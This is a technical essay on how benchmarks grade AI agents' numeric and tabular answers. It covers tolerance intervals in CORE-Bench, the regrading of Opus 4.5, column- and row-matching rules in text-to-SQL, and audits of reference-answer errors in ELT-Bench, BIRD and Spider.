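With three runs, the margin is always almost five times the standard deviation, but a standard deviation calculated from so few runs is unreliable. If the three results had happened to be 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, the accepted range would have been only 95.6 to 96.6. Even when the method's assumptions hold, about one correct run in 20 falls outside the accepted range. If a task has two independent questions of this kind, nearly one correct attempt in ten fails.

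The method is also useless for very noisy results. Siegel and colleagues excluded a paper whose code gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. The formula turns those two runs into an interval from −3.4 to 4.6, which contains every possible probability.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent's run varies in the same way as the researchers' runs did. At the hardest level, the agent chooses its own software versions, which can change the result. Nadgir and colleagues found a question whose answer changed under Python 3.12 and newer libraries, compared with Python 3.6, which the original paper had used. Researchers can't detect such differences by repeating the code three times in one environment.

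Three runs may also be too few to show that a result varies. In another task, the three original runs agreed, but several agents later failed without any visible mistake. The researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a result comes out differently one time in five, three runs will all give the usual answer about half the time.

### When the interval has no width

Only 17 of the 181 questions in CORE-Bench had answers that varied between runs. For a number that doesn't vary, the standard deviation is zero, so the margin is zero and only that exact value is accepted.

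If all three runs give 96.124991, an agent that reports 96.12 fails, although it is off by only 0.005. In the earlier example, where the runs varied, an answer that was off by 1.4 would have passed. The prediction interval measures how much the result changes from run to run, but not how people round it. An agent that reports every digit may also fail, because a different processor or library version can change the last few digits of the same calculation.

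A simple fix would be to widen the interval by half a unit in the last decimal place the question asks for. For two decimal places, this would add 0.005 on each side, so the grader would accept 96.12 and reject 96.13. The question would have to state the precision, because otherwise an agent could answer 100 and say it had rounded to the nearest hundred.

### The regrading of December 2025

This flaw attracted attention when a strong model came close to solving the benchmark. In late 2025, the team behind CORE-Bench tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 using CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and that some of the grading was wrong. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's authors, described what they found in *CORE-Bench is solved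 (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note dated 3 December. The score rose in two stages:

| Scaffold | Grading | Score of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

The first rise, of 36 percentage points, came from running the same model through different software, with the original grader unchanged. Kapoor didn't know why the difference was so large. He suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% with Claude Code, while the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with it than with CORE-Agent.

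The second rise, of 17 points, came from correcting errors in nine tasks. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight of them and accepted them all. They removed the ninth because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online. Some of the eight answers had failed because the correct result never varied, so the interval had no width and even a tiny numerical difference fell outside it. Others had failed because the question was unclear and the agent read it in a different but valid way. Kapoor doesn't say how many failed for each reason, so we can't tell how much of the 17 points was due to tolerance alone.

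Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the grading problems, including the rejection of "96.12" where the grader expected "96.124991…", and reports that the score rose from 42% to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the scaffold changed. Both statements are true, but about two thirds of the rise came before anyone changed a grade. A reader who saw only this summary could wrongly conclude that strict grading had hidden more than half of the model's ability.

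Even the 17-point correction is specific to this combination of model and scaffold. Kapoor gives no regraded score for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. That correction might have been smaller, since an agent that fails to get the code running has no correct answer for the grader to reject. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually validated score only for the top entry, which has 95.5%. The next entry, Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, still has its 62% from the original grader, so the gap between the two is partly a difference in grading.

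The reviewers also had a reason to look mainly at failures, and rereading failures alone can raise a score but not lower it. The 2026 follow-up also checked accepted answers, in an audit for shortcuts. It recounted the benchmark's errors and found them in 15 tasks, seven of which had grading errors from causes such as rounding, floating-point differences or more than one correct answer.

Nadgir and colleagues changed the grader in response. It now accepts numbers extremely close to either end of the interval, using a standard test that by default allows a difference of about one part in 100,000. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded. Neither change, as they describe them, would make the grader accept 96.12 when the reference is 96.124991, because the first allows a difference of only about 0.001 at that size and the second applies only when the reference is the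 rounded number. When the team used a language model to sort 56 failures on the corrected benchmark by cause, it still attributed two to precision or rounding.

In their later experiment with human users, the same researchers used a rule that handles rounding better. The person or agent first rounds the new result to as many decimal places as the published one and compares the two. The code is rerun, and a prediction interval calculated, only if they differ. The rule treats rounding and random variation separately, and a result that never varies can pass at the first step.

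### Why strong agents reveal grading errors

When the benchmark came out in 2024, the best agent solved about 21% of the hardest tasks, and nobody noticed these grading errors. Kapoor argues that many such errors become visible only when agents are capable enough to reach the right answer. Earlier agents often got stuck installing software and never produced numbers to compare. Opus 4.5 also solved some tasks by correct methods that the benchmark's designers hadn't expected.

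Arithmetic supports his point. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If an agent solves 20 tasks out of 100, the grader rejects 4 of those, which makes 84 failures in total. Someone who reads ten failed transcripts at random might well find no grading error. If an agent solves 95 tasks, the grader rejects 19 of them, which is most of the 24 failures. A reviewer would then notice the problem almost at once, even though the grader is no worse than before.

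Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and that people had to check the rest by hand. This is sensible advice for anyone with a high-scoring agent, but it comes late, because the same errors had been lowering scores from the start, though by less. An easier check would be to give the grader correct answers, written in several reasonable ways, before testing any agent. Submitting 96.12, 96.125 and 96.124991 to the original grader would have exposed the problem in 2024.

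### Tolerances from the original authors

Repeated runs are less helpful when the agent has to write its own code. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives agents an astrophysics paper and its data, with the key results removed from the text, and asks them to reproduce those results from scratch. Two correct programs can differ in how they draw random samples or approximate a calculation. Running the original program three times would show how much its results vary, but not how far another correct program's results might be from them.

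The researchers therefore asked the papers' own authors to supply the tolerances. The grader accepts a number if it differs from the published value by no more than the author's tolerance, and a task passes only if the grader accepts all its numbers. The main benchmark has 111 tasks from 20 papers, and most tasks were written by one of the source paper's authors.

Three of the published examples, one of them from an extra set of papers, show why expert judgement is useful in setting tolerances. In the first, the answer is the number of stars that meet four conditions, 864,268. In the second, it is three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, each with an uncertainty range, giving nine numbers between about 9 and 35. In the third, it is the typical error of a method for calculating gravity, 0.000011. An absolute tolerance of 0.1 might be reasonable for the black-hole masses, but in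 the third task it would accept an answer of zero. An author knows which differences could come from a reasonable choice of method and which would mean something had gone wrong.

The disadvantage is that other people can't easily check the author's judgement, whereas anyone with the code can recalculate a prediction interval from the runs using a fixed formula. An author who is used to seeing the same program give the same result may set the tolerance too narrow, and one who wants to be fair to other methods may set it too wide. Asking a second expert to solve a few tasks independently would show whether correct work falls within the limits.

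The scores reported so far are little help in judging how well these tolerances work. Ye and colleagues tested seven models, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, about the same as the best agent on CORE-Bench when that benchmark was new. Experts who read some of the transcripts attributed the failures mainly to agents giving up early, misunderstanding the method or running into technical trouble. But CORE-Bench already had undiscovered grading errors when its best scores were that low.

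## Comparing tables: format, column and row differences

If the answer is a table, the grader has to pair up rows and columns before it can compare values. It also has to recognise when two values that look different mean the same thing. A table with 200 rows and 12 columns has 2,400 cells, and under the usual rule one mismatched cell fails the whole table.

### Execution accuracy

That rule comes from text-to-SQL, where the standard score is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same table as the reference query. Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *SQLMorph*, a framework for testing text-to-SQL systems, write it as

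EX = (1/N) × Σ 1(Rᵢ = R̂ᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, Rᵢ is the table that the reference query returns for question i, and R̂ᵢ is the table that the system's query returns. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two tables are equal and 0 if they are not. A table with one wrong cell counts the same as an empty one.

The formula doesn't define "equal", and benchmarks define it differently, so, as with tolerances, scores are comparable only under the same rule. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, treats each table as a set of rows. *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap* (Royer, Oester and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ignores the order of the rows and any repeated rows, but not differences in the columns. *EvoSQL* (2026) reports one score that requires the columns to be in the same order and another that doesn't. Both scores require the rows to be in the same order, because the question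 may have asked for a particular order. Some graders also compare column names. *BADGER* (2026), a method for evaluating these systems in companies, gives an example of a query that fails because it names a column `revenue` where the reference has `total_revenue`.

### A correct table that fails in six ways

Suppose the shop owner asks, "For each courier, how many parcels did it lose in March, what share arrived late, and does it insure parcels?" The stored reference is this invented table:

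| courier | lost | late_share | insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 2 | 15% | true |
| Birch | NULL | 8% | false |
| Comet | 1 | 20% | true |

NULL is a database's marker for a missing value. Here it appears because the shop's file of lost parcels has no entry for Birch. The agent returns:

| insured | courier | late_share | lost | parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comet | 0.20 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | Arrow | 0.15 | 2 | 60 |
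| 0 | Birch | 0.08 | 0 | 50 |

The owner would learn the same things from either table, but a strict grader could reject the agent's for any of six reasons:

| Difference | Reference | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | Alphabetical | Highest late share first |
| Column order | `courier` first | `insured` first |
| Extra column | None | `parcels` |
| Missing value | NULL | 0 |
| True or false | true | 1 |
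| Percentage | 15% | 0.15 |

Row order is the least defensible reason to fail a correct table. Unless a query specifies an order, a database may return the rows in any order, so an agent could submit the reference query itself and still fail. In an example from *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), a user asks for all the products in a table, and the grader rejects the correct list because the stored answer happens to be sorted by product number.

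The missing value is harder to judge. If Birch lost no parcels, 0 is correct and arguably more helpful than a blank, but 0 is false if Birch doesn't report its losses. In the first example about this shop, treating a missing value as zero wrongly lowered the average delivery time from 4.33 days to 3.71.

### Ignoring the order of rows

An order-insensitive comparison sorts both tables the same way, for instance by courier, and then compares them row by row. If it also sorts the columns by name, it removes the first two differences in the shop example, but the agent's table still fails because of the other four.

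This rule would also pass an alphabetical list if the owner had asked for the couriers ranked from worst to best. Royer and colleagues give a similar example, "List the top three clients by spending, in order", for which BIRD's comparison accepts the right three clients in the wrong order.

A grader that compares each column separately can miss values placed in the wrong rows, as well as errors in the ranking. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (2025) proposes a score based on which values appear in a column and how often, regardless of row. If the agent swapped Arrow's 15% and Comet's 20%, the column would still contain the same three values. The grader should therefore keep each row together when it sorts.

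Royer and colleagues try to avoid both errors by choosing the comparison rule separately for each question. In their method, DF-Match, a language model decides whether the question specifies a row order and whether it fixes the number of rows. DF-Match also rewrites the reference query to find ties. If two clients tie for the highest spending, DF-Match accepts either as the top client, whereas BIRD's comparison accepts only the one that the reference query happened to return.

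The model classified 86.6% of BIRD's questions as having no required order, so ignoring row order is usually right. In a sample of 103 cases where DF-Match and BIRD's comparison disagreed, a human reviewer agreed with DF-Match in 96.1%. This strongly supports DF-Match over BIRD's comparison, though there was only one reviewer and the sample doesn't include cases where both rules made the same mistake.

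### Matching only the columns in the reference

Another looser rule requires only that the agent's table contain every reference column. In the shop example, it allows the extra `parcels` column. That column is useful to the owner because 15% of 60 parcels is stronger evidence than 15% of 7.

The rule also rewards an agent for hedging. If the agent can't tell whether "sent in March" refers to the order date or the dispatch date, it can return a count for each, and the grader will accept the result because one of them matches the expected answer. An agent could even return every column in the database and leave the user to find the answer.

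A grader that pairs columns by their contents instead of their names can pair the wrong ones. The `insured` column contains true, false, true. A column showing which couriers deliver at weekends could easily contain the same values, and the grader would accept it as the answer about insurance. This is most likely in short tables and in columns with few distinct values.

Neither of these rules changes the values, so the agent's table would still fail because of 0, 1 and 0.15. The grader must first convert values to a common form, and the right conversion depends on what the column means. Treating 1 as true is safe in a column of yes-or-no answers, but not in a column of counts. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), which describes a text-to-SQL system for financial data, combines column matching and order-insensitive comparison with a model judge for cases where fixed rules aren't enough.

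### Giving credit for each cell

Malekpour and colleagues replace the single verdict with a count of matching cells. Their software pairs the columns, then the rows, and calculates

precision = matched cells / cells in the agent's table

recall = matched cells / cells in the reference table

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Low precision means the agent returned too much, and low recall means it left something out. Both are calculated from the cells of one table, unlike grader precision and grader recall.

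The shop's reference table has 12 cells and the agent's has 15. If the software pairs columns by name and values must be identical, five cells match: the three couriers and two of the counts of lost parcels. Converting the values makes a large difference:

| Values treated as equal | Matched cells | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical values only | 5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
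| Also 1 and true, 0.15 and 15% | 11 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Also 0 and NULL | 12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The extra column accounts for the remaining loss of precision. The evaluator can ignore extra columns, which would raise every score in the last row to 1.00.

Partial credit can show that two failures were nearly right. One BIRD question asks for the names of certain schools and their "full street address". The reference query returns the name and street. The system MAC-SQL added the city and postcode. DIN-SQL added the state as well and took the school names from a different table. Both have an execution accuracy of 0, but their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.56. Even those scores seem low, because many people would expect a full address to include the city and postcode.

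The scores do not reflect how serious an error is. When Malekpour and colleagues made single changes to correct queries, removing the instruction to drop duplicate rows lowered F1 by 57 points, while removing a requested column lowered it by only 28. The missing column is the more serious error, because a user can delete duplicates but can't recover a column that isn't there. In the shop example, reporting 100 lost parcels for Comet instead of 1 would change only one cell out of 12. The table would still pass a recall threshold of 0.9, and the owner might drop a good courier because of it. Malekpour and colleagues intend their measures for diagnosing errors during development, which suits them better than deciding whether a table is correct.

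### How often layout decides the verdict

The effect of these rules on scores depends heavily on the benchmark. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on questions about Dutch government data. Even when given the right source tables, no model scored above 16% on a lenient form of execution accuracy that compared all the values in the two results and ignored column names and layout. Yet for 17% to 53% of the questions, depending on the run, the model's query selected the right data and returned the expected figures but still scored zero.

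The usual cause was a difference in columns. One user asked how much electricity the culture, sports and recreation sector in Amstelveen received in 2010. OpenAI's GPT 6 returned only the amount. The reference table also had columns for the region, year and sector, all of which were already in the question. Ignoring extra columns in the model's table wouldn't help, because that table is missing columns.

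Benchmark designers can prevent this by stating which columns they want. In *ABISS* (2026), Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues check their questions by having several models answer them. They give those models the instructions used to produce the reference queries, including one to return only the values requested, so that all the queries follow the same conventions.

Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, measured the effect of two looser rules on 49 questions about electricity meters. A large model that could retry failed queries had an accuracy of 35.5% under the strict rule. Ignoring column order did not change this figure, but also allowing extra columns raised it to 53.1%. Pairs of experts then reviewed 24 results that consistently failed even under the loosest rule, and both experts accepted 9 of them.

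*Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) used a looser comparison on 99 questions about cancer data, allowing differences in row order, column names and identifier columns. Few results passed only because of the looser rule, since most either matched the reference exactly or were very different from it. The rule still rejected some kinds of extra column, which may partly explain why the effect was so small. Either way, no standard correction can be added to every published execution accuracy.

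### Auditing every mismatched column in ELT-Bench

The most detailed count of these errors comes from a benchmark in which agents build whole tables. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) sets 100 extract, load and transform (ELT) tasks, in which an agent copies data from several sources into a central store and then reshapes it into tables that analysts can use. The tasks require 203 tables in total, and the main score for the transform stage is the share of those tables that are correct.

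The ELT-Bench grader already uses two of the looser rules. It sorts each table by a unique key before comparing it and allows extra columns, but every column in the reference has to match. The best agent in the original tests got 3.9% of the tables right.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) suspected that newer results were too low. Their co-author Tengjun Jin was also lead author on the original benchmark. They ran SWE-Agent, a scaffold from the first study, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The number of correct tables rose from 2 to 46 (22.66% of all tables). The new model completed the loading stage in 96 tasks. Of these, 9 passed in full, 6 lacked a required table, and 81 produced tables with at least one mismatched column.

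The researchers audited all 660 mismatched columns in those 81 tasks:

1. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 the task description, the source data, the reference tables, and the tested agent's code and output.
2. For each column, the auditing agent tried different queries until one reproduced the reference exactly. This showed where the tested agent's calculation had differed. It succeeded for 630 columns and flagged the other 30 as possible reference errors.
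3. A data engineer read every report and assigned each column to one cause.
4. Three annotators independently classified a random sample of 50 columns. On whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, they agreed 94.7% of the time.

The annotators in the last step worked from the auditing agent's reports, so their agreement shows that the reports were clear, but not that they were right. These were the causes:

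| Cause | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty query logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent: tables joined in the wrong way | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent: other mistakes | 64 | 9.7% |
| Benchmark: script rejected correct output | 156 | 23.6% |
| Benchmark: ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Benchmark: bad reference | 30 | 4.5% |

Zanoli and colleagues call the 156 columns "evaluation false positives" because the script wrongly reported an error, but in the terms used here they are false negatives. The mismatches include true/false written as 1/0, percentages written as fractions, different treatment of missing values, and tiny differences in decimals. In a column of gross national product growth rates, the agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba where the reference had 4.41. All 178 values in the column differed by a factor of exactly 100, so none matched.

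One column was ambiguously described as the number of football matches a team won "in the 2010 season". Seasons span two calendar years, and the agent used 2009/2010 while the reference used 2010/2011, so only about 40% of the values agreed.

The worst references were impossible to work out from the task. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user" of a website. The reference marked 56 posts by two users who ranked around 306th, each with a reputation score of exactly 995, but didn't mark posts by a user with a score of 87,393. Counting matching cells would also be a weak test of this column, because a column of all zeros would agree with the reference on 99.9% of the table's 91,966 posts.

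### What the repairs did to the score

Of the 81 failed tasks, 14 contained only agent mistakes, 12 contained only benchmark faults, and 55 contained both. Benchmark faults therefore affected 67 tasks, or 82.7%, but the agent had not solved all of these, because it also made mistakes in 55 of them.

To build the corrected benchmark, Zanoli and colleagues changed the script to accept the equivalent formats and removed the 30 columns with bad references. They kept the 32 ambiguous columns, arguing that agents should be able to handle unclear requests. That ability matters, but this benchmark tests it poorly because the agent works alone from a set of files and can't ask which season the user means. An agent that guesses correctly has not necessarily handled the ambiguity better than one that guesses wrong.

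They then graded the same agent and model with each repair separately and with both:

| Grading | Correct tables, of 203 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.66% |
| Bad references removed | 50 | 24.63% |
| Script repaired | 61 | 30.05% |
| Both repairs | 66 | 32.51% |

The repaired script accounts for most of the improvement. The two repairs together add 20 tables, one more than the sum of their separate effects, because at least one table needed both. A second agent, which used the same model with a different scaffold, rose from 41 correct tables to 66, which suggests that the repairs weren't specific to the first agent.

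The number of correct tables rose from 2 in the original study to 66 on the corrected benchmark. Of the 64 extra correct tables, 44 came from the newer model and 20 from the repairs to the benchmark. More than two thirds of the tables still fail after the repairs.

Removing the bad references was a cautious choice. Three engineers wrote their own queries for the 30 columns without seeing the stored answers, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 57.8% of the columns. Replacing the references with the auditing agent's suggestions would therefore have meant choosing one disputed answer over another. The disagreement also suggests that some of the columns had unclear descriptions as well as wrong values.

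### The blinded check of the repaired script

To check that the looser matching was justified, Zanoli and colleagues compared the repaired script's results with human judgement. They left out the bad references, sorted the remaining 2,202 columns into three groups, and sampled each group. Three engineers then judged whether the agent's column meant the same as the reference, without knowing either script's result.

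| Verdicts of the two scripts | Columns | Sampled | Judged equivalent by the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,572 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the repaired script accepts | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| Both reject | 474 | 15 | 7 |

The middle row is good evidence for the repairs, since the engineers agreed with the new script in all 20 cases. But by the 3/n rule of thumb, up to about 15% of the 156 columns could still differ in meaning.

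In the last row, the engineers accepted 7 of 15 sampled columns that both scripts had rejected. If that share held for all 474 such columns, the repaired script would still reject about 220 equivalent columns, more than the 156 it newly accepted. But a sample of 15 is too small for a reliable estimate, and the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 350.

It also conflicts with the audit, which attributed 442 of the 474 columns to agent mistakes. The other 32 are ambiguous. If nearly half of the 474 are equivalent to the reference, many of those 442 can't be agent mistakes. Alternatively, the engineers may have been too generous. A bad join can drop a few rows and leave a column looking almost the same, which is easy to miss when comparing values by eye. The engineers could help settle the question by reading the audit reports for those 15 columns after giving their verdicts.

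The paper's figures for this group are also inconsistent. It reports that the scripts agreed with the engineers on none of the 15 columns. But if the engineers judged 7 to be equivalent, they must have judged the other 8 to be different. Both scripts also judged those 8 to be different, so they agreed with the engineers on them.

The audit is also limited because it started from failures. The only check on accepted columns was the sample of 15, so the corrected score could still include wrong columns that happened to pass.

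### How rejected columns add up

Leaving aside the disputed group, the original script accepted 1,572 of the 1,728 equivalent columns and wrongly rejected the other 156, or about 9%. The error rate for whole tables can be higher, because a table passes only if every column does.

If a script rejects a share q of correct columns, and each rejection is independent of the others, a correct table with k columns passes with probability

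(1 − q)ᵏ.

ELT-Bench has 2,494 columns in 203 tables, or about 12 per table. If each correct column has a 9% chance of being marked wrong (q = 0.09), independently of the others, a correct table with 12 columns (k = 12) has a 0.91^12 ≈ 0.32 chance of passing.

The actual loss was smaller. With the original references, 61 tables passed the repaired script, and 46 of them (about three quarters) had also passed the original script.

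The main reason is that the errors cluster. If an agent writes true and false as 1 and 0, it will probably do so in every yes-or-no column of a table, but one such column is enough to fail the table. In four tasks, the auditing agent found that a single cause had affected every column in a table. In 100 correct tables of 12 columns each, 108 wrongly rejected columns would cause about 68 tables to fail if they were spread at random, but only 25 if they were concentrated four or five to a table.

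Table width also contributes to the difference. Jin and colleagues describe a typical table as having about eight columns, so some much wider tables must be raising the average. The formula gives 47% for eight columns, and narrow tables are also easier for an agent to get completely right. But 47% is well below three quarters, so width alone doesn't explain the difference.

Clustering reduces the effect of the script's flaws on the overall score but also makes them harder to detect from that score. For example, an agent that writes percentages as fractions can lose every table that contains a percentage, while an equally good agent that writes them in the expected format loses none. Reporting the share of matching columns alongside the share of matching tables would make this easier to spot.

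### When a fraction is a real fault

Not everyone would accept the two growth-rate columns as equivalent, because a table in a data pipeline usually feeds something else, such as a chart, a report or another table. If a chart adds a percent sign to whatever number it receives, it will show Aruba growing by 0.0441% instead of 4.41%. A rule that flags values above 3 would miss nearly all the countries growing faster than 3%. The error is easy to overlook because 0.0441 is a plausible number.

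Zanoli and colleagues reply that the description asked only for "the GNP growth rate of the country", and that a rate is normally a fraction. The second argument is doubtful, since economists usually quote growth as a percentage. The first is stronger, because the description didn't specify a fraction or a percentage, and a human engineer with the same instructions could have made the same choice as the agent.

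But the same argument applies to the football column. The description didn't specify the season, and the corrected benchmark still counts that answer as wrong. Zanoli and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the line between the two categories differently.

A better test is whether someone could convert the agent's column into the reference without going back to the source data. They could multiply fractions by 100 to get percentages or replace 1 with true, but they couldn't convert wins in one season into wins in another. This test also shows that replacing a missing value with 0 is more serious than it looks. Once Birch's blank has become 0, nobody can tell from the table whether the courier lost no parcels or kept no records.

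A grader can apply the test to percentages by looking at the whole column. If every value differs from the reference by a factor of exactly 100, the agent has used a different unit. If only some do, the column mixes units and should fail, because no single conversion would correct it. A grader that checks each cell separately and accepts either form would pass the mixed column.

As with the form of a single answer, the benchmark could mark the calculation and the unit separately. Anyone who plans to feed the agent's tables directly into other software should count a wrong unit as a failure or state every column's unit in the instructions.

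## Wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions

A grader can still fail a correct analysis even if it finds the right number, allows for reasonable rounding and matches every column. The reference answer may be wrong, as some were in ELT-Bench, or the question may have two reasonable readings when the benchmark stores an answer to only one.

Text-to-SQL is a good field for measuring how common these problems are, because the reference is a query that anyone can read and run again. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked two popular benchmarks this way, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. Each BIRD example has a question, a database, a reference query and often a hint about terms or formulas. They audited Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 distinct BIRD questions. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about large business databases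 on the data platform Snowflake, and they checked the 121 whose reference queries were public.

### Four kinds of faulty example

Sometimes the reference query doesn't answer the question as written. One Spider question asks for the daily weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for defining a point takes the longitude first, but the annotator put the latitude first, so the query looks up a place in north-western Ukraine. An agent that gets the order right returns a different result and fails.

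A reference query can also fit the question but be wrong because its writer misunderstood the data. A BIRD question about a card game asks what percentage of the cards without power are in French. The translations table has a row for each language a card appears in. The reference query divides the French rows by all the rows, which gives 12.97%. Counting each card once gives 14,892 out of 31,053, or 47.96%.

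Other errors come from misunderstanding the subject. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint equates this with K-12, an American term that includes kindergarten, so the reference query counts kindergarten pupils too. Several medical questions calculate a patient's age as the current year minus the birth year, which is one year too high for anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year.

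The last kind of problem is ambiguity. A BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix was slowest on the third lap, without specifying a year or whether to give the driver's name or ID number. The reference answer pools all years and gives the ID. In seven Spider questions, an agent fails unless it deletes quotation marks from the data, though the questions never mention doing this.

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
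|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the database | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one fault | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

Some examples have more than one fault, so the counts add up to more than the totals. Ambiguity is the most debatable category, but leaving out every example marked ambiguous would still leave 185 faulty examples in BIRD (37%) and 58 in Spider (48%).

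### How the auditors found the faults

The audit had three stages:

1. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model tested each example by running its own queries on the database, then wrote a report. It flagged 274 BIRD examples and 79 Spider examples.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked the reasons behind each flag, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the BIRD flags (83%) and 70 of the Spider flags (89%).
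3. They searched for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors that a company called Arcwise had found in an earlier manual review. This brought the totals to 263 and 76.

Nobody reviewed all the unflagged examples, so the true rates could be higher. Some of the same researchers later audited 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found faults in 61.1%. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that the model they used as a first reviewer in that audit caught only 24.5% of the errors that people flagged. The agent did much better on Mini-Dev, catching 138 of the 161 errors Arcwise found.

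The rates may be too high. The reviewers read the agent's argument before forming their own judgments, and a detailed argument can be persuasive. Their standard was also strict, since it counted an inaccurate hint as a fault even though every agent receives the same hint. Arcwise's more cautious estimate for the same questions is 32.3%. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues, 2024) also found errors in 49% of BIRD's finance examples. Estimates from the three groups therefore range from about a third to a half, and even the lowest is a serious problem for a benchmark whose leading systems are often a point or two apart.

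### What the corrections did to the scores

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, the 1,534 public questions from which Mini-Dev comes. They corrected 48 of them, changing the reference query in 41, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. In six cases they also added data so that certain wrong queries would no longer give the right result by luck. They then ran 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard on both versions. These are half of them:

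| System | Original score (rank) | Corrected score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (1st) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 81% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) |
| DTS-SQL | 60% (9th) | 56% (15th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 52% (16th) |

Scores rose for twelve systems and fell for four, and the average went from 62.4% to 70.5%. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from −7% for CodeS to +31% for CHESS. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from "wrong" to "right", and 8.0 changed from "right" to "wrong". If the corrected verdicts are correct, the original grader had a recall of about 77% and a precision of about 87%. These figures are rough because some of the questions also changed between the two runs.

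CHESS gained 26 correct answers. For 12 of them, the researchers had changed only the reference query, and 11 of CHESS's 12 original queries matched the corrected reference, so those 11 were clear false negatives. In five of the 12, including the French cards, the annotator had forgotten to count each item only once. For the other 14, the researchers had also changed the question or hint, so CHESS had a clearer task as well as a better reference.

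Repairing the reference queries alone produced almost all of the overall rise. When the researchers did this in a separate test, leaving the questions and hints as they were, the 16 scores averaged 70.4%, almost the same as with all the corrections, and CHESS scored 80%.

Correcting a reference can also lower a score, because a system that made the same mistake as the annotator loses credit for its wrong answer. CodeS lost credit for two answers this way, both of which counted duplicates. But 10 of its 13 losses came on examples where the question or hint had also changed, and its score rose from 56% to 58% when only the references were corrected. So when the questions and hints changed too, its score fell mostly because it handled the new wording badly. Contextual-SQL fell from 73% to 69% when only the references changed, so its first place had depended partly on credit for wrong answers.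 A model trained on BIRD's examples could have learned the annotators' habits, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this.

### How far to trust the new ranking

With 100 questions, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about 9.5 points. The systems originally ranked 5th to 16th were all within 9 points of each other, so a small change in score could move one of them many places. GSR dropped nine places even though its score rose.

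The change in a single system's score is easier to judge, because each system was tested twice on the same 100 questions. CHESS gained 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 30, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. It is probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because it is the largest gain among 16 systems. CodeS gained 9 correct answers and lost 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

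The corrected ranking may be no more reliable than the original. Thinking Machines tested five open-source systems on a corrected version of all of Mini-Dev, and OpenSearch-SQL ranked first, ahead of GenaSQL. In the 100-question test, OpenSearch-SQL was 11th and GenaSQL was joint first. The later test used newer underlying models for both systems, which may explain the reversal. Still, the 100-question test is much better evidence that BIRD's original ranking was unreliable than that CHESS or GenaSQL is the best system.

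The researchers corrected 48 BIRD examples, but the average system's verdict changed on only about 24 questions, so fewer than half of BIRD's verdicts were wrong. In the special schools question, for example, an agent that follows the hint returns the stored answer, and the largest school may be the same whether or not its kindergarten is counted.

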